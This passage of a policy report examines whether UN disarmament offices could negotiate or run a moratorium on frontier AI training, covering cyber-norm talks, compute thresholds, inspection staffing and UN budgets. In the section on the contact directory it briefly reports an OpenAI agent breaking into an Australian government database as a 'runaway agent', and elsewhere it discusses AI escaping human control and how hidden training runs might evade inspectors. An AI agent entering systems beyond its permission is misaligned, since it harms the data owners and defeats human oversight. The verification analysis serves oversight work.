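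That last argument is weak because the states that banned blinding lasers kept nearly everything they valued in the technology, including the freedom to develop better lasers. A halt on frontier training would stop the improvement that companies and governments most want. Advocates believe that this improvement is also the source of the danger, which is a serious reason to stop it, but none of the seven halts required leading powers to give up anything as valuable.

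A narrower ban would have better precedents. States could, for example, ban AI systems designed to help make biological weapons without giving up medical AI. Amodei proposed something close to this in the Security Council, and few governments would defend using AI to make such weapons. But the ban would be limited in scope, like the laser protocol. Developers could still train more powerful models, so it would not protect against a general-purpose system that escaped human control.

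## What came of the UN's talks on cyberspace and on emerging technologies in general?

UN disarmament bodies have taken up subjects as broad as AI at least three times: new weapons of mass destruction in 1975, cyberspace in 1998 and emerging technologies in general in 2024. None of these talks has produced a binding rule. The talks on cyberspace got furthest, producing voluntary norms in 2015 and a permanent UN forum in 2025.

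### The Soviet proposal of 1975

In September 1975 the Soviet Union asked the General Assembly to take up a ban on developing and manufacturing new types of weapons of mass destruction, and submitted a draft treaty. It wanted to stop such weapons before anyone had built them, much as campaigners for a moratorium want to do with superintelligence. The draft left states to specify the weapons in later negotiations. The Assembly sent the proposal to the negotiating body in Geneva that later became the Conference on Disarmament.

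Western governments preferred to ban weapons one at a time, as each became identifiable. They argued that a state cannot keep a promise about weapons that nobody has defined, that inspectors would not know what to look for, and that a broad ban could hold back peaceful research. In 1977 the Soviet Union offered a revised draft that included a definition and allowed separate agreements on particular weapons, but it did not persuade the Western governments.

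Banning weapons one at a time had mixed results. In 1974 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on altering the environment for military purposes, for example by causing earthquakes or changing the weather. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1975, and the General Assembly approved the treaty in December 1976. In 1979 the two countries jointly proposed a ban on radiological weapons, which would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. These weapons were easy to define, but the talks stalled, partly because some states also wanted the treaty to forbid attacks on nuclear power stations.

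States in the General Assembly eventually settled on asking the Conference on Disarmament to watch for new types of weapons of mass destruction and to recommend negotiations if anyone identified one. The Conference does not appear to have recommended any. New weapons of mass destruction still share item 5 of its 2026 agenda with radiological weapons.

The Western advice to wait for a specific weapon is hard to apply to frontier AI. States can ban a weapon after the first prototype appears, but advocates of a pause fear that an AI system could escape control soon after someone builds it.

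### From "information weapons" to eleven norms

Russia brought cyberspace to the First Committee in 1998. Its first draft resolution raised the possibility of a legal ban on developing, producing or using especially dangerous "information weapons". States dropped the proposed ban before the talks started. In the final version, resolution 53/70, adopted without a vote that December, the Assembly instead asked governments for their views on threats, definitions and possible international principles.

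The Assembly then turned to small groups of governmental experts, which met behind closed doors. It has set up six since 2004, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Four agreed on reports, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021, as Meyer explains in *Global Cyber Security* (2026). The first group ended without a report in 2005, as did the fifth in 2017.

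In 2013 the experts agreed that international law applies in cyberspace, and much of the argument since has been about how it applies. The 2017 group's talks broke down over that question. The United States wanted the report to confirm that states may defend themselves against cyberattacks and that the laws of war cover cyber operations. Cuba objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations.

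The most important result came in 2015, when the experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms, which the Assembly endorsed by consensus. Under these norms, governments should not damage critical infrastructure such as power grids, attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. They should also help each other after an attack, report software vulnerabilities and respect human rights online. States could follow all eleven norms and still develop hacking tools for their own use and build up their cyber forces.

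### Opening the talks to every state

In 2018 Russia proposed continuing the talks in an open-ended working group, while the United States made a rival proposal for another small expert group. The Assembly approved both, and both groups reached consensus in 2021. A second working group, chaired by Singapore's ambassador, Burhan Gafoor, held 11 sessions between 2021 and 2025.

In *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*, Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026) studied all 11 sessions for UNIDIR to learn what helped states agree. The number of states that spoke rose from 77 in the first session to 88 in the last, with a notable increase among African states. Women made 37% of the statements in the first session and 55% in the sixth. Gafoor sent delegations questions before each session and moved forward in small steps, with annual progress reports, so states did not have to settle everything at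 the end.

Dominioni and Persi Paoli also credit UNODA, the group's secretariat. At states' request, the office wrote technical papers that helped delegations understand each other's positions. One surveyed existing training programmes, and another set out what a country needs to join a global directory of contacts. Their judgement of the UN's help is not independent, because UNIDIR also supported the talks. But the papers are a fair example of what UNODA can do on a technical subject when states ask.

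The directory opened in May 2024 and lists diplomats and technical experts whom other governments can contact directly during a cyber incident. UNODA, UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technologies, ran the first exercise in using it.

States disagreed throughout the talks about whether to write new rules or implement existing ones. Russia wants a binding agreement, while most Western governments think states should first follow the norms they already have. Dominioni and Persi Paoli found that this disagreement slowed the talks, as did worsening international tensions and many governments' worries about sovereignty. Russia considers existing law sufficient for autonomous weapons, so its support for treaties evidently depends on the technology.

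The group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. States added nothing to the eleven norms and postponed the question of how international law applies to cyberspace. Their main achievement was agreeing on a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, 27 years after Russia's first resolution. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* called the consensus a significant breakthrough but criticized states for watering down the language on putting the norms into practice.

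### The Global Mechanism's first year

The Mechanism held its first meeting on 30 March 2026, and disputes began almost immediately. Russia complained that UNODA alone had guided the nomination of the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. Russia did not oppose López herself, but it objected to the "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless a state objects before a deadline (Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026)).

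States confirmed that the Mechanism would make all its decisions by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. They could not agree on an agenda for July or on who should appoint the leaders of two "thematic groups", in which experts would discuss practical problems. López planned to choose the leaders after consulting states, but Russia, China, Iran and others wanted every state to approve them.

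The July session went better. States adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027, and López confirmed Australia and Egypt to lead the group on emerging threats and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the group on helping countries build their skills, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Some states still objected to how she had chosen them. Russia again asked for legally binding agreements, and it proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

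Outside experts had more trouble getting in. EU Cyber Direct reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to attend. Any state could block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of the 50 run or study the networks under discussion. The same rule could do even more damage in talks on frontier AI, where a single government could keep out a rival's developers or its own critics.

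The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. AI will probably come up in the group on emerging threats. At the July session, several governments warned that AI helps attackers find vulnerabilities and makes attacks quicker and cheaper. Others did not want the Mechanism to repeat other UN forums' work on AI. López also co-chairs the Global Dialogue on AI, which could help connect the two subjects, but she cannot widen the Mechanism's agenda without every state's agreement.

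### Have the norms changed how states behave?

Meyer, who advises the Swiss group ICT4Peace, thinks governments often break the norms. He points to malware that states have apparently placed in rivals' power grids, water systems and transport controls. In one of the best-known breaches, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine on 23 December 2015, the day the Assembly endorsed the norms. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

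Such cases show that the norms do not reliably stop a determined government, but the norms may still have some effect, since nobody knows how many attacks governments considered and decided against. States also keep their operations secret, and the number of known attacks depends partly on how hard people look for them.

A study of a similar promise shows how hard the question is to answer. In September 2015 the United States and China agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. The security company FireEye then reviewed break-ins by 72 hacking groups that it believed to be based in China or working for Chinese interests. It found in 2016 that successful break-ins had fallen sharply, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Without the earlier figures, the agreement would have looked like a clear success.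 Possible causes of the decline included reforms in the Chinese armed forces and American criminal charges against Chinese officers. FireEye could count only the attacks it detected, so some of the decline may also have come from hackers hiding better.

The UN norms are harder to test than that agreement, because they apply to every state and have no single target that researchers can count. ICT4Peace has proposed that governments review each other's conduct, as they already do at the Human Rights Council. This would at least make them explain themselves in public. The Mechanism could adopt such reviews only by consensus, so the governments whose conduct is most in question would have to agree to them.

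### How the Disarmament Commission lost its technology item

The UN Disarmament Commission usually works on two subjects at a time in three-year cycles. In 2024 it began a cycle on nuclear disarmament and on "common understandings" about emerging technologies and international security. Its working group on technology held ten meetings that year, according to the *Report of the Disarmament Commission for 2024* (2024). UNODA presented a report on new technologies, and delegates then heard from experts on military AI, digital technologies, biology and chemistry, space, and electronic warfare, with roughly one meeting for each topic. Governments including the United States also presented their own initiatives.

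The group met seven more times in 2025 (UN Press, *Concluding Session, Disarmament Commission Approves by Consensus Draft Reports to General Assembly*, 2025). Its chair, Julia Rodríguez of El Salvador, wrote an informal summary to help states agree on recommendations (UN Disarmament Commission, *Chair's summary*, 2025). That November, the First Committee approved a resolution on the Disarmament Commission's work by 168 votes to 1 (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting*, 2025).

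The final session opened on 6 April 2026, and the United States refused to accept an agenda that included emerging technologies. It said the Commission was the wrong forum and accused the UN of seeking "centralized governance", according to *UN Disarmament Commission Suspends Meeting over U.S. Objections* (Flatoff, 2026). The United States had apparently not objected to the same subject a year earlier. The Commission could not adopt an agenda, so delegates moved to informal talks, partly about how the Commission should work.

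Germany and Russia said they regretted this. On 9 April UNODA's deputy head, Adedeji Ebo, called the failure to complete the cycle a "tangible loss" in *Opening Statement to the United Nations Disarmament Commission* (Ebo, 2026). The session was due to run until 24 April. It is unclear how the informal talks ended, but without an agenda the Commission could not formally recommend anything after two years of preparation.

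This also weakened two proposals on AI at the UN. Russia had wanted to discuss military AI in the Commission, and the Secretary-General's Advisory Board had suggested that the Commission write guiding principles on emerging technologies. Both proposals depend on the Commission, where the United States has now refused to discuss the subject.

The Commission's problems began long before 2026. In 2006 it reached consensus only on procedural reports, according to Reaching Critical Will. It held no substantive session between 2018 and 2022, partly because of a dispute over American visas for delegates, as UN Press' *Disarmament Commission* shows. But in 2023 it agreed on recommendations for building trust between states in outer space. These concerned measures that an expert group had proposed ten years earlier, so delegates had a detailed text to start from. The group on emerging technologies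 had no such text and had to cover almost every new technology.

### How long does a broad subject take?

The table compares the talks on broad technologies with two treaties that states completed more quickly. It measures time from the first UN proposal, resolution or formal discussion. "Agreed text" means principles, norms or conclusions, not a decision to keep talking.

| Subject | Start | First agreed text | Treaty text |
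|---|---|---|---|
| New weapons of mass destruction | 1975 | None | None after 51 years |
| Cyberspace and international security | 1998 | 2010, after 12 years | None after 28 years |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013 | 2019, after 6 years | None after 13 years |
| Emerging technologies | 2024 | None | None after 2 years |
| Altering the environment in war | 1974 | 1976, the treaty itself | 1976, after 2 years |
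| Cybercrime | 2019 | 2024, the treaty itself | 2024, after 5 years |

If a government proposed a resolution on frontier AI in 2027 and the talks went at the pace of those on cyberspace, states would agree on a first report in 2039 and a set of norms in 2044. This is probably too pessimistic, since states agreed on principles for autonomous weapons in six years, half the time the first cyberspace report took, but even that is a long time in AI.

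Neither a narrow subject nor the support of the major powers has guaranteed a treaty. The narrow subject of altering the environment did lead to one, but there is no treaty on radiological weapons, which are also a narrow subject, even though the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the proposal together.

Cybercrime is a stronger counterexample, because it is a broad subject and Russia started those talks too. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin work on a treaty. Five years later it adopted the treaty without a vote. The negotiations took place outside the First Committee, with support from the UN's drugs and crime office rather than UNODA. Negotiators could also vote if they failed to reach consensus, which put pressure on everyone to compromise.

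The most important difference was probably how much governments had to give up. The cybercrime treaty requires them to criminalize hacking and online fraud and to share evidence, but it does not restrict their own cyber operations. Countries might therefore agree fairly quickly on a treaty that required them to punish the criminal use of AI. A moratorium on training frontier models would be much more like the arms talks, because it would restrict the leading powers themselves.

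### Shared language, or process in place of restraint?

Defenders of these talks say their value often shows up later. Ebo argues that shared understanding and common language can make progress possible elsewhere. The cyber talks offer some evidence for this. More than 100 states have published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace, alone or through a regional group, according to EU Cyber Direct's *A new era in cyber diplomacy*. Countries that had little to say about cybersecurity in 1998 now have trained diplomats and someone to call in a crisis. The talks also continued during the war in Ukraine, when other channels between Russia and the West closed.

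Critics can reply that governments have kept adding bodies and procedures around the same eleven norms. States wrote the norms in 2015 and did not add to them in the next ten years, while cyberattacks became more frequent and more damaging. In 2025 they described their own working group as a confidence-building measure, which Meyer called a "display of immodesty". The permanent Mechanism could make this worse. EU Cyber Direct points out that the old working groups had to agree before their mandates ran out, and that the Mechanism has no such deadline. But delegates no longer need to spend time arguing about which body should come next.

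The critics are right that the talks have not visibly restrained the strongest states. But the talks took the place of limits only if governments would otherwise have accepted limits, and there is little sign that they would have. The United States and its allies did not want a cyber arms treaty in 1998, and Russia's conduct in Ukraine gives them good reason to doubt that Russia would keep one. Norms and a directory of contacts are still better than nothing for a state with few cyber defences.

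The case for patience is weaker for a moratorium on frontier AI. A norm against attacking power grids can still prevent later attacks if states are slow to agree on it, but a moratorium meant to stop a dangerous system from ever existing has to take effect before the system is built. Supporters of a moratorium could lose years in a forum of this kind, and governments could cite the talks as a reason not to act on their own.

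The contact directory could be useful much sooner. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database in 2026, Australia's immediate need, as in any other cyber intrusion, was to reach someone who could find out what had happened and stop it. Governments could use the directory for such cases without a new treaty, and probably without a new mandate. The affected country could also cite the norm about territory. A government that did not know about a runaway agent has not knowingly allowed its activity, but it could not claim ignorance after a warning.

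## What would running an AI moratorium take, and what do the offices have?

A moratorium on frontier training would take many more people than the handful who can run a contact directory, because someone has to find the computers, check what they are doing and decide when a developer has broken the rules. UNODA has no inspectors and about 60 regular posts for its work on every kind of weapon.

### The work involved

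| Task | What it takes | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Define what stops | Technical drafting, then agreement between governments | Small secretariat with outside advisers |
| Keep a register of large computing sites and chips | Declarations by governments and companies, sales records from chip makers | Small secretariat to compile it, inspectorate to check it |
| Inspect sites | Trained teams, equipment and a legal right to enter | Inspectorate |
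| Test models | Engineers, computing power and secure access to the models | Specialist laboratory |
| Receive incident reports | A standard form, a secure channel and staff on call | Small secretariat |
| Judge breaches | Reliable evidence, then a political decision | Inspectorate for the facts, governments for the verdict |
| Revise thresholds | Regular scientific advice and a fast way to decide | Small secretariat and a scientific panel, with governments deciding |

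UNODA already does simple versions of some of these jobs. It keeps the UN Register of Conventional Arms, in which governments voluntarily report their imports and exports of tanks, warships and other heavy weapons. A register of AI chips could begin the same way at little cost. But nobody checks the arms register, and a government with a secret data centre would leave its chips off a similar list.

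A small team could also handle incident reporting. More than 130 contacts from about 80 countries took part in the first exercise with the UN's cyber directory, according to the *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026).

Inspection and testing need a different kind of organisation. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher and colleagues (2025) propose a new body modelled on the IAEA. It would monitor chips and carry out "challenge inspections", in which one country requests a visit to a suspicious site in another. The strictest proposals also call for policing AI research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, so investigators could interview many of them. They still consider this one of the weaker parts of the plan.

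### From a threshold to a number of sites

Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval above 10²² FLOP. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. Assume that a training run gets useful work from 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The upper threshold then takes

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours.

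A thousand chips would reach the higher threshold in 29 days. At the 2025 price in the draft agreement, roughly $31,000 a chip, they would cost $31 million, which many companies and almost any government could afford. The lower threshold takes a hundredth as much computation, so eight chips, costing about $250,000, would reach it in 36 days.

| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
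|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 days | 10 years |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 50,000 | 8 minutes | 14 hours |

Large sites are easy to find. Companies often announce them, and Scher points out that one H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a centre with 50,000 uses as much as a town. But a centre that size could pass the upper threshold overnight. An inspector who came every three months would probably miss the change, so the inspectorate would need staff or monitoring equipment there all the time.

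Small sites would be harder to detect, but their owners would need longer to do anything forbidden. A thousand chips draw about as much power as a factory might, and 16 would fit in an ordinary office building. The 16 H100s that the draft agreement allows outside monitored facilities could cross the lower threshold in 18 days without approval, and the inspectorate might never know. In Scher's talk, a few months before the draft came out, the limit was eight chips. The higher limit exempts many small owners from monitoring but halves the time an unmonitored run would need.

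Ten owners with 16 chips each could together reach the upper threshold in about six months. They would have to train one model across ten places, which is inefficient over ordinary internet connections, though researchers are trying to make it easier.

The number of sites to watch depends heavily on which threshold the inspectors enforce. A million chips would fill 20 centres of 50,000 chips, 1,000 centres of 1,000, or 125,000 groups of eight. The world has several million chips of this class, and most are in big data centres. Inspectors who enforced only the upper threshold could watch perhaps a few thousand sites. To enforce the lower one, they would also have to watch universities, hospitals and start-ups in almost every country.

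Suppose there were 1,000 sites and two inspectors visited each one four times a year. If every visit took each inspector four working days, including travel and the report, the visits would take 32,000 working days a year. That is full-time work for 160 inspectors, before counting managers, analysts and interpreters. Keeping one person at each site around the clock would take about 5,000 people, since covering every shift at one site takes roughly five. Reliable monitoring devices would save most of that labour.

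### Finding out what the chips did

Inspectors at a data centre would face much the same problem as nuclear inspectors, who compare the material a plant should have with what they can find. A site with 1,000 chips has 8.76 million chip-hours in a year. A forbidden run would use 8% of them, a gap that careful auditors should notice. At a site with 50,000 chips, the same run would use only 0.16%, which breakdowns and idle time could easily hide.

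Scher describes several ways to monitor chips more closely. Chips could report their own workloads, but the government being monitored might own the chips and have skilled people tamper with them. Inspectors could instead limit the flow of data between groups of chips. In a large training run, the groups constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas chips that answer users' questions send each other much less data. The limit would work until developers learned to train models with less communication between groups.

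Another method is to rerun part of the work. The owner logs everything the chips did, and inspectors repeat a random sample elsewhere to see whether the results match. If 0.16% of the log entries were false, the inspectors would need to rerun about 1,900 entries for a 95% chance of finding a false one. That seems manageable, but the inspectors would need the company's models and data, and the log would have to account for every chip. Scher calls all this early-stage research.

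New chips would be easier to track. Scher estimates that roughly three factories make the main processing component of nearly all AI chips, so inspectors could count chips as they left the factory. This would not cover chips that companies already own.

### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Even perfect monitoring of a FLOP threshold would protect less each year as training became more efficient. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents.

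Epoch's figure is for the cost of using models and partly reflects cheaper hardware, so it does not directly measure how fast a training threshold becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues cite a slower rate for training itself, with the computing needed for a given level of ability falling threefold a year. The table uses 13-fold as a fast case and shows how many chips could do in 29 days what takes 1,000 chips today.

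| Years from now | At threefold a year | At 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 chips | 77 chips |
| 2 | 111 chips | 6 chips |
| 3 | 37 chips | Fewer than 1 |
| 4 | 12 chips | Fewer than 1 |

After a little over four years at the slower rate, a training run at the lower threshold would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today. At the faster rate, that point would come in less than two years. A cluster too small to concern inspectors now could then train the kind of model the moratorium was meant to prevent.

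A pause would probably slow this progress, since developers learn a lot from large experiments, and a ban on research would slow it further. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. An annual review could easily come too late for a jump like that.

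Governments could lower the threshold as methods improved. To keep pace with a threefold improvement each year, they would have to cut the threshold from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3 × 10²³ after one year and 10²³ after two. Each cut would bring more sites under inspection and anger more owners. The agreement would also need a way to make the cuts quickly, because one government could block them under a consensus rule.

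### Posts and budgets at the UN

Neither office was set up to run an AI moratorium, and both are shrinking. In the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), the Secretary-General proposed cutting UNODA from 73 regular posts to 58 and its regular budget from $19.1 million to $16.7 million. That is about 0.5 percent of the UN's regular budget. Donors fund additional UNODA projects, but they usually choose the subject.

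UNODA can't take on chip inspections without a very large new budget. It had planned to create two posts in 2026 to deal with weapons of mass destruction and the risks of rapid scientific and technological change, but the revised plan dropped both. Under that plan, the office would also run shorter fellowships with fewer participants, hold more meetings online and publish a disarmament yearbook with "fewer or no infographics".

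DPPA is bigger but has even less to do with technical verification. The Secretary-General proposed cutting its regular posts from 283 to 226, with a budget of $98.7 million. That includes a $50 million grant to the Peacebuilding Fund, leaving less than $49 million for the department. In budget negotiations, states decided to keep five of the posts marked for abolition, according to the UN General Assembly's *Questions relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025). They included a senior election specialist and the head of the branch that researches the Security Council's practice. DPPA's special political missions have separate budgets, but their staff are in places such as Libya and Yemen and have other work to do.

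Both offices expected further savings in 2027, because some of the cuts took effect partway through 2026. The plan put these at about $410,000 for UNODA and $339,000 for DPPA.

UNIDIR has the most relevant expertise of the three. It had 77 full-time-equivalent positions in 2025, 20.5 of them in the programme that covers AI, cybersecurity and other new technologies. It also studies verification, and one of its ideas is "demonstrative verification", procedures that let states show they are complying even if a treaty has no detailed inspection rules. That could be useful for an AI agreement whose parties were not ready to admit inspectors.

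But UNIDIR depends almost entirely on donations. It received $12.7 million in 2025 and spent $13.6 million. Donors let the institute decide how to use only 7% of their money. For 2027 it projects income of $10.2 million and spending of $14.4 million, a $4.2 million deficit that would use up about 40% of its remaining funds. The forecast is cautious, and new donations may close part of the gap. Still, an inspectorate needs more dependable funding, because a government that disliked its findings could stop paying.

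### The cash shortage and the UN80 reform

These cuts are part of UN80, the reform Guterres launched in March 2025 to make the UN cheaper and better organised. The UN was also running out of cash. It began 2025 with a $135 million deficit, and by the end of September it had collected 66.2% of that year's dues, down from 78.1% a year earlier, according to Global Issues' *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025). The United States, China and Russia were among the countries that had not paid in full.

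That dependence is awkward for a moratorium because the United States and China together owe about 42% of the regular budget, and their companies would be the main targets of inspections. If either country withheld its dues for any reason, a monitoring office paid from that budget would have to slow its work.

States approved a UN regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026. Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025) reported that the UN would abolish 2,900 positions on 1 January and that more than 1,000 staff departures were already final. In the budget negotiations, states also asked the Secretary-General to absorb the cost of new mandates "within existing resources where appropriate". They turned down a new junior post in the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Sponsors of an AI resolution might therefore win a mandate with no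 new staff to carry it out.

UN80 does not merge UNODA with another department. To save money, states approved a plan to move seven or eight UNODA posts from New York and Geneva to Vienna in mid-2026. The IAEA and the nuclear-test-ban organisation are also in Vienna, so an office there could learn from people who run monitoring systems, but the posts cover regional disarmament, outreach and fellowships rather than verification. UNIDIR expects closer "strategic alignment" with UNODA but wants to keep the autonomy that its statute gives it.

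The Secretary-General's plan would partly merge DPPA with the Department of Peace Operations, which runs peacekeeping. DPPA's peacebuilding office would join units that help disarm former fighters, reform security forces and support courts and prisons. One assistant secretary-general would lead the combined office and report to the heads of both departments. The plan would also merge the two departments' gender units and combine two senior jobs that oversee different regions into one. States kept one senior post that the plan would have abolished, and put it in charge of police and mine action.

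The merger could help DPPA in its usual work, since the same war often involves mediators, peacekeepers and people rebuilding the courts. But it would add no one who understands data centres, and it would keep senior managers busy with reorganisation when an AI proposal would need their attention.

### The scale of existing inspectorates

The table gives rounded figures for recent years. The UNODA and DPPA figures cover only regular posts and budgets, and the DPPA figures exclude the grant to the Peacebuilding Fund.

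| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention | About 4 | A few million dollars at most, with meetings | Nothing; it collects states' reports |
| UNODA | 58 | $17 million | Nothing routinely |
| UNIDIR | 77 | $14 million | Nothing; it does research |
| DPPA | About 230 | $49 million | Nothing technical |
| Nuclear-test-ban organisation | About 300 | $130 million | Signs of nuclear explosions, from more than 300 stations |
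| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | About 500 | Over €80 million | Chemical weapons sites and industrial plants |
| IAEA | About 2,500 | Over €400 million | Nuclear material, along with work on nuclear safety and medicine |

UNODA's support unit for the Biological Weapons Convention shows what the office can run on a small budget. The unit services meetings and collects forms in which governments describe their laboratories and disease outbreaks. Many governments don't send the forms, and the unit has no power to check whether the forms it receives are accurate. States never agreed to create an inspectorate for the convention, and talks on inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

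The test-ban organisation does much of its monitoring from a distance, since an underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive gases. An AI training run produces no comparable signal.

The OPCW is probably the best guide to the minimum size of an AI inspectorate. Its inspectors can visit several thousand industrial plants. In a normal year they visit a couple of hundred, many of them chosen partly at random. Inspecting a sample works fairly well for plants that would need time and visible changes to make weapons, but it would work less well for a data centre that could break the rules in 14 hours.

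Such bodies also take time to build. States opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature in 1993, and the OPCW began work in 1997. At the threefold annual rate, the computing needed for a dangerous model would fall by a factor of 81 over those four years. Governments would need a temporary arrangement, such as halting the largest known projects while they recruited inspectors.

### Access to models, chips and people

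Running a moratorium would take access to AI companies as well as money and staff. The companies that train frontier models are mostly American and Chinese. They operate much of the world's AI computing, some of it in data centres abroad, and employ many of the people who understand the models. UNODA cannot demand that a company show it a model, and a General Assembly resolution would not give it that right.

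Scher sees private ownership of AI as an important difference from nuclear weapons, which governments own. But inspectors already enter private chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires member governments to pass laws that let inspectors in, and it has rules to protect trade secrets during visits. An AI treaty could do the same. The hard part would be getting the United States and China to accept inspections, since inspectors might learn how a company trains its models or what an army uses them for.

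Security would also limit access. A developer that let a UN laboratory hold a copy of its best model would worry that spies could steal it. Inspectors could instead test the model on the developer's machines, but they would have to trust equipment that the developer controlled. To reduce that reliance, they might bring their own testing software and choose the tests at the last minute.

The UN would also struggle to hire the people it needed. AI companies can pay an experienced researcher several times a UN salary. UNIDIR already worries about keeping staff because it pays many of its Geneva researchers in dollars, which have lost value against the Swiss franc, and had budgeted no raise for 2026. An inspectorate could borrow specialists from governments and universities, as UN bodies often do. But many of the best candidates have worked, or hope to work, for one of the companies under inspection,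 so the inspectorate would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

### Could national institutes do the technical work?

Supporters of a UN role can reply that the UN need not build a laboratory, because several governments already have institutes that test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, more people than UNODA has in all its regular posts. National institutes could run the tests, police could look for undeclared chips in their own countries, and UNODA could receive the results, put them in a common format and circulate them.

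This is a realistic division of labour for incident reports and routine test results. The signatories of the September and Paris declarations already want to share such information. A team about the size of the biological weapons unit could collect it, perhaps with a few engineers to spot reports that made no sense. Smaller countries would benefit most, because they have no institute of their own and depend on what companies choose to publish.

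Relying on national AI institutes works less well for a moratorium. China and the United States would not accept assurances from each other's institutes that companies had stopped. The institutes also depend on governments that may want their own companies to win. If the UN could only pass on what each government sent, a cheating government would report that it was complying, and UNODA would circulate the report.

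The IAEA deals with this by having each country keep accounts of its own nuclear material, which international inspectors then check. An AI agreement could do something similar by having institutes from two rival countries test the same model or rerun the same sample of a data centre's work. If their results differed, a third institute could repeat the test. The UN would need few technical staff for this, but the host government would still have to let foreign experts in.

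UNODA keeps lists of specialists and laboratories, nominated by governments, that the Secretary-General can call on to investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. Under this arrangement, the Secretary-General sent a team to Syria in 2013, with staff from the OPCW and the World Health Organization, which confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin. The team needed the Syrian government's permission to enter and had no mandate to say who was responsible. A similar list for AI could help after a serious incident, when investigators know where to look, but it would be much less useful for finding a secret training run.

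## Should these offices lead, or should another body?

UNODA and DPPA could run the negotiations that decide who inspects data centres, even though they cannot do the inspections themselves. The alternatives are the UN's civilian bodies on AI, a new agency modelled on the IAEA, and a direct agreement between a few powers outside the UN.

The best argument for the two offices is that they already do this kind of work. UNODA knows how to help governments turn a first draft into a treaty, DPPA can mediate between rivals, and neither would have to wait for states to found an organisation. The civilian bodies suit the subject better, since companies train frontier models mainly for civilian customers. Only a new agency would have its own inspectors. A deal among a few powers would start with the governments that can stop the training, and nearly 200 others could not delay it.

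### The UN's civilian track

In 2023 Guterres appointed a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, to advise on how the world should govern AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven prominent international initiatives. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, took part in none. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) recounts that the group also found "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" but no global framework to coordinate them.

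*UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists the seven remedies the advisory body proposed: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a data framework and an AI office in the Secretariat. None of these could order a developer to stop. The advisory body did not recommend an international agency at that stage, but thought states might need one with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious.

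States acted on the first two proposals. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Assembly did so without a vote, as a Swiss foreign ministry voting table shows (EDA, 2025). Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

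The agreement had broken down by February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members over American objections, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine abstained because one member, Andrei Neznamov, is Russian. The panel reviews existing research and writes a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel can therefore tell governments how likely people are to lose control of AI, but it cannot tell them to pause development.

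The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its chairs were Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who also leads the UN's cyber mechanism. One of its four themes was helping countries that lag in AI catch up, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

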